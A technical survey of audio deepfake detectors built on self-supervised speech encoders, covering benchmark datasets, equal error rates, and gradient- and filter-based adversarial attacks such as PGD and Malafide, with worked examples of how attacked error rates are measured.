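# Adversarial robustness of audio deepfake detectors built on self-supervised encoders

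## How self-supervised speech encoders are used to detect audio deepfakes

Audio deepfake detection is the task of deciding whether the speech in a recording comes from a real person or is a machine's imitation. The imitation may come from a text-to-speech system, which turns written text into speech in a chosen voice, or from voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another person's. Researchers call both kinds spoofed speech and call genuine recordings bona fide. They first studied detection to protect speaker verification, where a service checks a caller's identity by voice, and now also work on it to combat fraud and disinformation.

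Many of the strongest current detectors combine a self-supervised encoder with a smaller classifier, called the detection head. The encoder is a neural network that has learned from unlabelled speech to turn a waveform into a sequence of feature vectors. The detection head uses those vectors to classify the recording as real or fake. On standard benchmarks, the best of these detectors misclassify fewer than one recording in a hundred, but an attacker can make them err far more often by altering the audio. Even without an attacker, the error rate depends heavily on the encoder and the test recordings.

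### Scores, thresholds and the equal error rate

A detector gives each recording $x$ a score $s(x)$. In the ASVspoof challenges, the main series of public tests in this field, a higher score means that the recording is more likely to be bona fide. To get a decision, the user picks a threshold $t$ and accepts every recording that scores at least $t$. A false acceptance passes spoofed speech as bona fide, and a false rejection flags bona fide speech as spoofed. Their rates on a test set are

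$$P_{\mathrm{FA}}(t)=\frac{\#\{\text{spoofed } x : s(x)\ge t\}}{\#\{\text{spoofed } x\}},\qquad P_{\mathrm{FR}}(t)=\frac{\#\{\text{bona fide } x : s(x)<t\}}{\#\{\text{bona fide } x\}}.$$

Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which they meet:

$$\mathrm{EER}=P_{\mathrm{FA}}(t^{*})=P_{\mathrm{FR}}(t^{*}).$$

On a finite test set, both rates change in small steps and may not meet exactly. If they don't, the evaluator interpolates or takes the closest point. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%, and a value above 50% means that spoofed recordings tend to score higher than bona fide ones. On a collection of 19,963 bona fide and 11,816 spoofed recordings, an EER of 11% means that the detector rejects about 2,200 bona fide recordings and accepts about 1,300 spoofed ones.

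The EER makes a detector look better than it would in use, because the evaluator chooses $t^{*}$ using the correct answers and chooses a new one for every test set. A detector in use has a single threshold, fixed beforehand. In *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?*, Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues (2026) found that one detector's EER averaged 6.99% over 14 test sets, but rose to 12.46% when they pooled the scores from all 14 sets under one common threshold.

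### How the encoders learn from unlabelled speech

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, introduced the encoder of that name, and most later encoders share its layout. Seven convolutional blocks turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on all the others, then adds context. During pretraining, a mask hides about 49% of the vectors from the Transformer, in spans of at least ten. A separate module replaces each original vector with an entry from a learned codebook. The task is to pick out the true entry $q_t$ for a hidden time step from a set $Q_t$ that also holds 100 wrong entries, taken from other hidden steps of the same recording. With $c_t$ as the Transformer's output at that step, the contrastive loss is

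$$\mathcal{L}_m=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q\in Q_t}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\kappa$ is 0.1. The loss falls as $c_t$ moves closer to the right entry than to the wrong ones. The encoder comes in two sizes, with 95 million and 317 million parameters.

Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept this objective but changed the data, pretraining XLS-R on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, most of it from the European Parliament. The model has three versions, with 317 million, 965 million and 2.16 billion parameters, and detectors mostly use the smallest.

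Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained HuBERT to predict a label for each frame in hidden spans of speech, without a contrastive task. The labels were cluster numbers, which they got by sorting short frames into 100 clusters with k-means, using standard spectral features. After this first round of training, they clustered the network's own internal features into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels. HuBERT comes in three sizes, with 95 million, 317 million and 964 million parameters.

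To train WavLM, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended this method by mixing background noise or a second speaker into some recordings, over less than half of their length, while keeping the labels of the original speech as the target. The network therefore has to separate the main speaker from the other sounds to fill the gaps. They trained it on 94,000 hours of audio, and the large version has 317 million parameters.

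None of these tasks involves telling real speech from fake. Researchers use the encoders anyway because labelled spoofed speech is scarce and comes from a limited number of synthesis systems, so a detector trained only on this data tends to overfit to those systems. Features learned from a wide range of real speech may reduce this overfitting.

### One recording through XLSR-AASIST

*Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by joining the smallest XLS-R to AASIST, a detector originally built to work directly on the waveform (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021, *AASIST*). The combination, XLSR-AASIST, has become a common reference detector.

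The detector takes 64,600 audio samples as input, about four seconds. It cuts longer recordings to this length and repeats shorter ones until they fill it. The last layer of XLS-R outputs 1,024 features for each of 201 time steps. A linear layer reduces the 1,024 features to 128, and the detection head treats the resulting 128-by-201 grid of features over time as an image. Pooling shrinks the image to 42 by 67, and six convolutional blocks then produce 64 feature maps of that size.

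The head then uses a small attention network to give every point in the maps a weight. A weighted sum over time produces 42 vectors, one per position on the feature axis, and a weighted sum over features produces 67 vectors, one per position in time. Jung and colleagues called these the spectral and temporal nodes. In the original AASIST, spectral nodes corresponded to frequency bands because the first layer was a bank of frequency filters. In XLSR-AASIST, the feature axis holds learned combinations of encoder features, so spectral nodes no longer correspond to frequency bands.

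Each set of nodes forms a graph in which every pair is linked. A graph attention layer updates each node with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from each pair, and a pooling step keeps the highest-scoring half. The remaining 21 spectral and 33 temporal nodes enter a joint graph, which has separate attention parameters for spectral, temporal and mixed pairs. A "stack" node receives information from all the others but sends none back. Two copies of this stage run in parallel so that they can specialise in different artefacts, and the head keeps the larger of their two values at each position.

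The head then condenses the graph into a 160-dimensional embedding by concatenating five vectors of 32 numbers each. These are the maximum and the average over the spectral nodes, the maximum and the average over the temporal nodes, and the stack node. A final linear layer maps the embedding to two scores, one for spoof and one for bona fide, and the bona fide score can serve as $s(x)$.

Almost all of the detector's weights are in the encoder. XLS-R has 317 million, while the original AASIST, including its own first layers, has only 297,000. Tak and colleagues still trained the whole detector, using errors at its two outputs to adjust the head and, at a very low learning rate, to fine-tune XLS-R.

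### Frozen encoders

The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the layers after it. Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026), in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, used this design for Spoof-SUPERB, a comparison of 20 encoders. They summed the features from every encoder layer using trainable weights, since different layers carry different information. A linear layer then reduced each time step to 256 numbers, an average over time gave one vector per recording, and a few small layers classified it. For an encoder with 1,024 features, the reduction to 256 takes about 260,000 weights, so training adjusts roughly a thousandth as many weights as fine-tuning does.

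Freezing the encoders makes them easier to compare, because differences in the results then come from the pretrained features and not from how well each encoder adapts. However, freezing usually lowers accuracy. The cleanest measurement of this comes from a related task, spoof diarization, which finds the spoofed stretches within a recording and groups them by the method that made them. In *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026), freezing WavLM-Large raised the error on spoofed stretches by 9.0 points and tripled the error on known spoofing methods. The fine-tuned systems in that paper also had trainable layer weights, but these stayed within 2.3% of an even mixture for all three encoders, so training barely favoured any layer when it could also change the encoder itself.

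### The test recordings

Most published results use a few datasets. The oldest in regular use is ASVspoof 2019 LA, which is based on studio speech from about 100 speakers. LA stands for logical access, meaning that the fakes come from speech synthesis and voice conversion, not from replaying a recording to a microphone. Six spoofing systems (A01 to A06) produce the fakes for training and development, and thirteen (A07 to A19) produce those for evaluation, so the evaluation error mostly reflects systems that were not in the training data.

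Tak and colleagues trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on ASVspoof 2021, which has harder test conditions. Its LA part passes speech through codecs and telephone or internet transmission. Its DF (deepfake) part applies lossy compression, adds speech from other sources and contains fakes from more than 100 algorithms. The challenge's best baseline system had an EER of 0.55% on development data and 9.26% on the LA evaluation.

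ASVspoof 5 replaced the studio recordings with audiobooks that volunteers read at home on their own equipment. Its three parts share no speakers (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026, *ASVspoof 5*). The numbering of systems restarts, so A01 in ASVspoof 5 is a different system from A01 in ASVspoof 2019.

| Part of ASVspoof 5 | Spoofing systems | Speakers | Bona fide recordings | Spoofed recordings |
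|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A01–A08, all text-to-speech | 400 | 19,000 | 164,000 |
| Development | A09–A16, text-to-speech and voice conversion | 785 | 31,000 | 110,000 |
| Evaluation | A17–A32, the same two kinds plus adversarial attacks | 737 | 139,000 | 542,000 |

Seven of the sixteen evaluation systems (A18, A20, A23, A27 and A30 to A32) pass the output of another spoofing system through a filter tuned to fool a detector or a speaker verifier. Two of them filter the output of systems from the development part (A20 uses A12, and A23 uses A09), so they are not entirely new to a detector tuned on that part.

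Some earlier ASVspoof data contained shortcuts, such as differences in the silence before and after speech, that revealed fakes for reasons unrelated to how they sound. Wang and colleagues evened these out in ASVspoof 5 and removed evaluation speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, a popular pretraining corpus. But XLS-R's pretraining data includes the audiobook corpus from which ASVspoof 5 comes, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge a possible overlap for both XLS-R and WavLM. An encoder that has already processed some of the bona fide test speech may do better on it than on speech from new speakers.

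In-the-Wild contains recordings found online, with unknown processing. The usual protocol has no training split for it, so it tests whether a detector generalizes to audio that wasn't prepared for a challenge. The worked example above uses this dataset, which has 19,963 bona fide and 11,816 spoofed recordings.

### Clean accuracy by encoder and by corpus

Spoof-SUPERB shows how much the EER varies with the encoder and test corpus in the absence of adversarial attacks. Ali and colleagues trained every detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA alone and tested it on eight collections. Besides those above, they used Deepfake-Eval-2024 (deepfakes that circulated in 2024), Famous Figures, and ASVspoofLD, which adds noise and reverberation to the 2019 recordings. The table gives the EER in percent for seven of the 20 encoders and for a plain spectrogram without pretraining.

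| Frozen encoder | Parameters | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 317M | 2.0 | 14.1 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 316M | 2.0 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| WavLM Large | 317M | 2.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 20.6 |
| HuBERT Large | 317M | 2.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| HuBERT Base | 95M | 4.9 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
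| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95M | 4.7 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 18.7 | 40.9 | 28.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317M | 7.7 | 18.9 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 28.6 |
| Spectrogram only | – | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 46.5 |

Pretraining clearly helps, and the pretraining data seem to matter more than model size. XLS-R and the large wav2vec 2.0 have the same training objective and parameter count, but XLS-R, pretrained on 128 languages, has a mean EER of 17.4%, while wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on English audiobooks, has one of 28.6%. The large HuBERT outperforms the small one, but the two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 perform about the same, contrary to Ali and colleagues' statement that large versions consistently beat small ones.

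The ranking of the top encoders is less certain than their mean EERs suggest. UniSpeech-SAT, a relative of HuBERT with extra training on speaker identity, beats XLS-R on 2021 LA and In-the-Wild. XLS-R leads on average because of Famous Figures, where its EER is 29.6% and UniSpeech-SAT's is 46.6%. Without that corpus, the two means are 15.7% and 15.6%. Each figure also comes from a single training run, as is common in such benchmarks. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, no encoder had an EER below 40%.

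Fine-tuned detectors start from a much lower EER. Tak and colleagues reached 0.82% on 2021 LA and 2.85% on 2021 DF with the best of three runs of XLSR-AASIST. On 2021 LA, the EER rose to 7.65% when they replaced XLS-R with AASIST's original filters and to 4.48% when they trained without random distortion of the audio. A much simpler head raised it only to 1.19%, so the head contributed the least of the three.

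Fine-tuning does not remove the gap between corpora. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, trained XLSR-AASIST with a shorter schedule and measured 0.5% on 2019 LA, 1.6% on 2021 LA and 11.0% on In-the-Wild. Kulkarni and colleagues independently trained the same kind of detector and measured 0.22% on 2019 LA and 11.19% on In-the-Wild.

A detector with a lower error rate on 2019 LA can have a higher one on In-the-Wild, which consists of audio from the internet. Kulkarni and colleagues also fine-tuned six encoders of about 100 million parameters with the same head. HuBERT Base had the highest error rate of the six on 2019 LA (3.75%) but the lowest on In-the-Wild (9.06%), while an early version of a multilingual HuBERT had the lowest on 2019 LA (0.49%) and the highest on In-the-Wild (13.58%).

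Training data affects the results as much as the encoder does. In *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure* (2023), a detector with a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 encoder had an EER of 0.22% on 2019 LA after training on that corpus. The EER was 3.45% when the fakes in training were vocoded speech (real recordings resynthesised by the last stage of a speech synthesiser). More varied training data can reduce the error, but not on every test set. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained XLSR-AASIST on nine corpora instead of one, its EER fell from 11.19% to 2.12% on In-the-Wild but rose from 0.22% to 1.88% on 2019 LA. The same detector still had an EER of 22.76% on one track of the ADD 2022 challenge, another public test.

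## Gradient-based perturbations and the limits set on the attacker

Clean tests measure error rates on recordings that nobody altered to deceive the detector. An attacker can instead take a spoofed recording that the detector rejects and make small changes to its waveform, called adversarial perturbations, until the detector accepts it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) were the first to test this attack on detectors of spoofed speech, and it succeeded.

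A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each audio sample, that the attacker adds to the recording $x$. Let $\theta$ stand for the detector's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the audio to raise the loss. The set $\Delta$ of permitted changes is called the perturbation budget. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the fake with a real recording.

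If $z_b$ and $z_s$ are the detector's bona fide and spoof outputs, the usual cross-entropy loss for a spoofed recording is $\log(1+e^{z_b-z_s})$, so an attacker raises the loss by raising $z_b$ relative to $z_s$. The same method can also make real speech look fake, but a fraudster usually wants fake speech to be accepted as real.

### FGSM and PGD

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ has one entry per audio sample, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that sample's value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to alter an entire input in one step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

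$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every sample in the waveform moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

These small changes add up. Suppose a detector's score were a weighted sum of $n$ samples, with weights of average magnitude $m$. FGSM would match the sign of each change to that of its weight and shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and if all weights were equally large, it would typically shift the score by only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For the 64,600 samples that XLSR-AASIST takes as input, the FGSM shift would be about 254 times as large. A detector can therefore cope with random noise and still fail against an FGSM perturbation of the same size. Goodfellow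 and colleagues, who worked with images, argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to apply to them.

Real detectors are not exactly linear, so the best direction changes as the audio changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the update as

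$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the altered recording after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes the recording outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted recording. If the budget caps the change per sample, the projection clips any larger change to the cap. If the budget caps the total energy, the projection scales down the whole perturbation.

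PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that no small step improves, even when a better one exists within the budget. Evaluators therefore often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. On two image datasets, Mądry and colleagues found that such runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

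That evidence does not cover speech, where the number of steps can matter a lot. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) kept the budget fixed and adjusted the number of steps so that PGD would succeed about equally often against three detectors. When the budget capped the change to each sample, they used 20 steps against AASIST and 100 against RawGAT-ST, an older detector with a similar design. The attack still succeeded less often against RawGAT-ST.

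The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also contains a factor that shrinks towards zero when the detector is confident and correct. Taking the sign removes this factor, but if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the attack has no direction to follow. This is one cause of gradient masking, in which a detector appears robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack.

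### Three kinds of budget

Software usually represents a waveform as numbers between −1 and 1. The simplest limit on a perturbation $\delta$ caps the change to any one sample at $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. The cap does not vary with loudness, either between recordings or within one.

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the perturbation, in decibels. An SNR of at least $R$ decibels requires

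$$\|\delta\|_2\le 10^{-R/20}\,\|x\|_2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Each additional 20 dB divides the permitted amplitude by ten. This budget adapts to the loudness of the recording, but the attacker can distribute the noise over time in any way. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, used it to attack classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, though for tasks such as emotion recognition and not for deepfake detection. Their main setting was 30 dB, and they also tried values from 24 to 36 dB.

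The third kind of budget restricts the form of the change. The attacker may only pass the speech through a linear filter with a fixed number of coefficients, so the limit is the filter's length, which has no direct equivalent in decibels.

To compare the first two kinds, take speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.05. The RMS amplitude is the square root of the average squared sample. At 30 dB, the perturbation can have an RMS amplitude of at most

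$$0.05\times10^{-30/20}\approx0.0016.$$

Now suppose that the budget is a cap of 0.01 per sample, and that the attack changes every sample by the full amount. The perturbation then has an RMS amplitude of 0.01, and the SNR is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.01}\approx14\ \text{dB}.$$

This perturbation has more than six times the amplitude of the one at 30 dB, and 40 times the energy. If the speech had half the amplitude, the noise permitted at 30 dB would also halve, but the cap of 0.01 would stay the same, so the SNR under that cap would fall to 8 dB.

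Both attacks could appear in a paper simply as "PGD", and published settings differ even more than these two. Kayhan and Yan used a cap of 0.005 per sample and, in a second attack, a limit of 1.0 on $\|\delta\|_2$. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) used a cap of 0.002 per sample. Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) limited $\|\delta\|_2$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*. The table converts these limits to SNR for four seconds of speech (64,600 samples) with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, assuming that the attack uses its whole budget. PGD may use less of a per-sample cap, in which case the SNR is higher.

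| Use of PGD | Stated limit | Largest RMS amplitude of the perturbation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.01 per sample | 0.0100 | 14 dB |
| Kayhan and Yan | 0.005 per sample | 0.0050 | 20 dB |
| Kayhan and Yan | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le1.0$ | 0.0039 | 22 dB |
| *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* | 0.002 per sample | 0.0020 | 28 dB |
| Mousavi and colleagues | SNR of 30 dB | 0.0016 | 30 dB |
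| Kawa and colleagues | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le0.1$ to $0.2$ | 0.0004 to 0.0008 | 36 to 42 dB |

The largest published budget in the table permits a perturbation with about 13 times the amplitude that the smallest permits. A detector that withstands PGD at 42 dB may fail completely at 20 dB, so comparing results between papers requires knowing the budget, the number of steps and the loudness of the speech.

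Some attacks have no fixed budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Kayhan and Yan also used, searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the detector, so the size of that perturbation is part of the result.

### Malafide

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, replaced added noise with a filter. Each sample of the filtered audio is a weighted sum of nearby samples in the original, and the filter $m$ is the list of $L$ weights. The attacker collects spoofed recordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from one synthesis system and looks for

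$$\max_m\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}s(m*x_i),$$

where $*$ stands for filtering (convolution) and $s$ is the detector's bona fide score. Gradient steps change the filter while the detector's weights stay fixed. PGD solves a new problem for each recording, with 64,600 unknowns for four seconds of audio. Malafide solves one problem for all recordings from the system, and a filter with 1,025 weights has only 1,024 unknowns, because the weight in the centre is always 1.

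This centre weight lets the original speech pass through unchanged. The other weights, $v$, add earlier and later copies of the speech at various strengths. If $X(f)$ is the strength and phase of the speech at frequency $f$, the filtered speech has

$$Y(f)=\big(1+V(f)\big)\,X(f),$$

where $V(f)$ depends only on the added weights. The filter can make a frequency louder or quieter or shift it in time, but it cannot create sound at a frequency that the speech lacks. Noise can. Where $V(f)$ is close to −1, the filter nearly removes the frequency, along with any synthesis artefacts there.

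Panariello and colleagues, for example, trained a filter for the system A10 against RawNet2, a detector that works directly on the waveform. The filter strongly weakened the sound around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz, which they took to indicate where RawNet2 finds A10's artefacts. This interpretation is plausible, although such a filter shows only which changes raise the score.

Longer filters offer finer control but damage the speech more. At 16,000 samples per second, a filter with 65 weights spans 4 milliseconds and can distinguish frequencies roughly 250 Hz apart. The longest filter that Panariello and colleagues tried has 4,097 weights and can distinguish frequencies about 4 Hz apart, but it spreads each sound over a quarter of a second. In informal listening tests, the researchers heard reverberation with the longer filters. These filters also distorted the voice so much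 that the fakes no longer fooled the speaker verification system.

The filter's length does not limit how much it can change the audio. In the original method, the weights around the centre start as random numbers whose squares add up to about 1, whatever the length. For a signal with equal energy at all frequencies, the difference between the filtered and original audio would be as strong as the signal, an SNR of 0 dB. Speech has a different spectrum, but the calculation explains why one cannot use SNR to rank a filter attack against 30 dB noise. Alavi capped the sum of squares when training detectors against such filters, but tested them with an uncapped Malafide attack.

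### What the attacker needs to know

A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the detector under test. Kayhan and Yan justify assuming this access with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They add that a defence that succeeds in this setting also covers attackers who know less. That would be true if the test used the best possible perturbation, but it uses only those the evaluator found. When the gradients are poor, these can be weaker than perturbations computed on another detector.

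By contrast, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for image detectors, describes white-box attacks as largely unrealistic because deployed systems rarely expose their weights. This objection is strong for closed commercial services but weak for detectors with public weights. A detector with a frozen XLS-R encoder and an unreleased head falls in between, because the attacker can download the encoder.

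An attacker without access to the weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute detector and apply it unchanged to the target. This transfer attack requires some guesses about the target, but Kawa and colleagues point out that these guesses are often easy, because certain architectures are popular and most detectors prepare the audio in similar ways.

Studies disagree on what makes a good substitute. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a large convolutional network worked better on a smaller version of that network than on a network of another type. Kawa and colleagues first suspected that transfer depended on shared input features, but it remained about as strong when they switched to different features. They concluded that perturbations transfer well between networks of similar size. Each study tested only three detectors, so the effects of size and architecture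 are hard to separate.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) is a far more controlled comparison of 60 image detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone, a type of pretraining or training data. If this also holds for audio, the popularity of XLS-R makes the attacker's task easier.

The attacks also differ in when the attacker does the optimisation. PGD needs the complete recording in advance and a separate optimisation for each one, so it suits someone who uploads a finished clip but not someone who speaks through a voice converter on a live call. With a universal attack such as Malafide, the attacker optimises a filter beforehand and can then apply it to new speech in real time. Learning the filter requires fakes from the same synthesis system, which are easy to get for anyone who runs that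 system.

Papers use "universal" to mean different things, however. Panariello and colleagues learned a separate filter for each of the thirteen spoofing systems in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, using half of the recordings, and tested it on the other half. Alavi learned a single filter for all the spoofed recordings in a test corpus. This filter is less specialised, but the attacker does not need to know which system produced a recording.

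An attack on a digital file assumes that the detector receives the modified file without further changes. Panariello and colleagues note that slight distortions can make added perturbations ineffective. A filter is less sensitive to delays because its effect doesn't depend on when the recording starts.

### Why a budget does not guarantee inaudibility

Whether a person hears a change depends on its frequency, its loudness and the other sounds that mask it. None of the three budgets accounts for these factors. Under a 30 dB budget, for example, an attacker could put all the noise from the worked example into pauses that make up a tenth of the recording. The noise there would have an RMS amplitude of 0.005, with no speech to mask it. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the overall SNR does not guarantee inaudibility, and included an attack shaped by a model of human hearing.

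Some researchers have used listeners to choose or check their perturbation limits. Kawa and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate altered recordings and chose limits at which the volunteers noticed no distortion: 0.0005 per sample for FGSM and 0.1 on $\|\delta\|_2$ for PGD. Slight background noise became audible at their higher settings, which went up to 0.001 per sample. Kayhan and Yan describe their perturbations as perceptually small, but their cap of 0.005 per sample is ten times Kawa and colleagues' FGSM limit. The small cap alone is not evidence that listeners would miss the perturbations, though the comparison doesn't prove that they would notice, because the two studies also differ in the loudness of the speech and the type of attack.

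An attacker may not need the change to be inaudible. The victim of a phone fraud has no original to compare with the altered version, and some noise on a call is normal. If the detector works alone, with no listener and no speaker verification, Panariello and colleagues expect that even strong distortion may matter little. A perturbation budget therefore mainly makes experiments comparable, and is only a rough model of what a real attacker would accept.

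### From the first attacks to ASVspoof 5

Liu and colleagues began this line of work by training three convolutional networks on ASVspoof 2019 LA and attacking them with FGSM and PGD, in both white-box and transfer settings. They altered the spectrum and rebuilt the waveform from it, so their limits of 0.1, 1 and 5 apply to logarithmic power values and are not comparable with the limits in the table above. In their listening test, which used PGD with a limit of 5, five people heard two versions of a recording and chose the one that matched a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though PGD with this limit had reversed most of the detectors' decisions. With so few listeners, the test could have missed a subtle difference.

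*Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (2020) soon followed with two defences, smoothing and training on attacked speech. Kawa and colleagues later attacked the waveform directly, using fakes from over 100 generation methods. The Malafide attack then introduced filters, and one of the three detectors it targeted had a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

ASVspoof 5 was the first edition of the challenge to include adversarial attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, four of the seven filtered systems (A18, A20, A23 and A30) use Malafide filters learned against AASIST. For a detector such as XLSR-AASIST, these are transfer attacks, so its error on them may be much lower than under a white-box attack. The other three systems use only Malacopula, a non-linear relative of Malafide that A30 also applies. Malacopula learns a separate filter for each speaker to make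 a speaker verification system more likely to accept the voice, and it does not use a deepfake detector's gradients.

The unfiltered systems in the development and evaluation data may also have been tuned against detectors. The organisers let the researchers who supplied the fakes submit samples to substitute detectors and adjust their synthesis systems based on the scores. Wang and colleagues regard this as a black-box attack because it needs only scores, not gradients. They could not reliably estimate how much each contributor had tuned a system this way.

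## What an error rate under attack measures

An attacked EER is the equal error rate of a detector after an attacker has altered some of the test recordings. It depends on the detector and the perturbation budget, but also on which recordings the attacker altered, which detector supplied the gradients and where the evaluator set the threshold. Studies that make these choices differently can report very different figures for the same detector.

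### Which recordings, which detector, which threshold

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the detector under test and $\theta'$ the weights of the detector that the attacker optimised against. The attack turns a spoofed recording $x$ into $A_{\theta'}(x)$. If the attacker alters only the fakes, the false rejection rate stays the same and the false acceptance rate at threshold $t$ becomes

$$P_{\mathrm{FA}}(t)=\frac{\#\{\text{spoofed } x : s_\theta(A_{\theta'}(x))\ge t\}}{\#\{\text{spoofed } x\}}.$$

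The parameters $\theta'$ and $\theta$ are equal in a white-box attack and different in a transfer attack. The attacked EER is the error rate at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

Panariello et al. and Alavi applied adversarial filters only to the fakes. On In-the-Wild, Alavi learned each filter on 4,000 fakes and computed the EER from the other 7,816 fakes and all the real recordings. Kawa et al. attacked the whole test set, including real speech, so their attacks could raise the EER by making fakes look real or real speech look fake. Only some of the spoofing systems in ASVspoof 5 use adversarial filters, so its overall EER combines results for filtered and unfiltered fakes.

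### A worked example

Suppose that a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for bona fide speech, written $N(2,1)$, and $N(-2,1)$ for spoofed speech. With equal standard deviations of 1, the two error rates meet halfway between the means $\mu_b$ and $\mu_s$, and

$$\mathrm{EER}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_b-\mu_s}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here the threshold is 0 and the EER is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%.

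An attack then raises every fake's score by 3, which moves the spoof mean to 1. An evaluator who recomputes the EER moves the threshold to 1.5 and gets $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 30.9%. A detector in use keeps its threshold at 0, so it accepts $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, of the attacked fakes and still rejects only 2.3% of real recordings. The recomputed EER measures how well the best-placed threshold could separate attacked fakes from real speech, and the acceptance rate at the fixed threshold measures how many fakes get through.

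If the attack moves the spoof mean to 3, the recomputed threshold is 2.5 and the EER is 69.1%. An EER above 50% means that the attacked fakes tend to score higher than real speech. The scores still carry information, since reversing every decision would give an EER of 30.9%. But the defender cannot use a reversed rule, because it would accept unattacked fakes, which still score around −2. The rise in EER from 50% to 69.1% makes little practical difference at threshold 0, where the detector now accepts 99.9% of the attacked fakes, up from 97.7% when the two means were equal.

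The table adds three cases in which the attack also changes the scores of real speech.

| Effect on the scores | Bona fide mean | Spoof mean | Recomputed threshold | EER | False acceptance at 0 | False rejection at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Fakes raised by 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Fakes raised by 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 69.1% | 99.9% | 2.3% |
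| Real speech lowered by 3 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Fakes raised and real speech lowered by 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both raised by 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.3% | 84.1% | below 0.1% |

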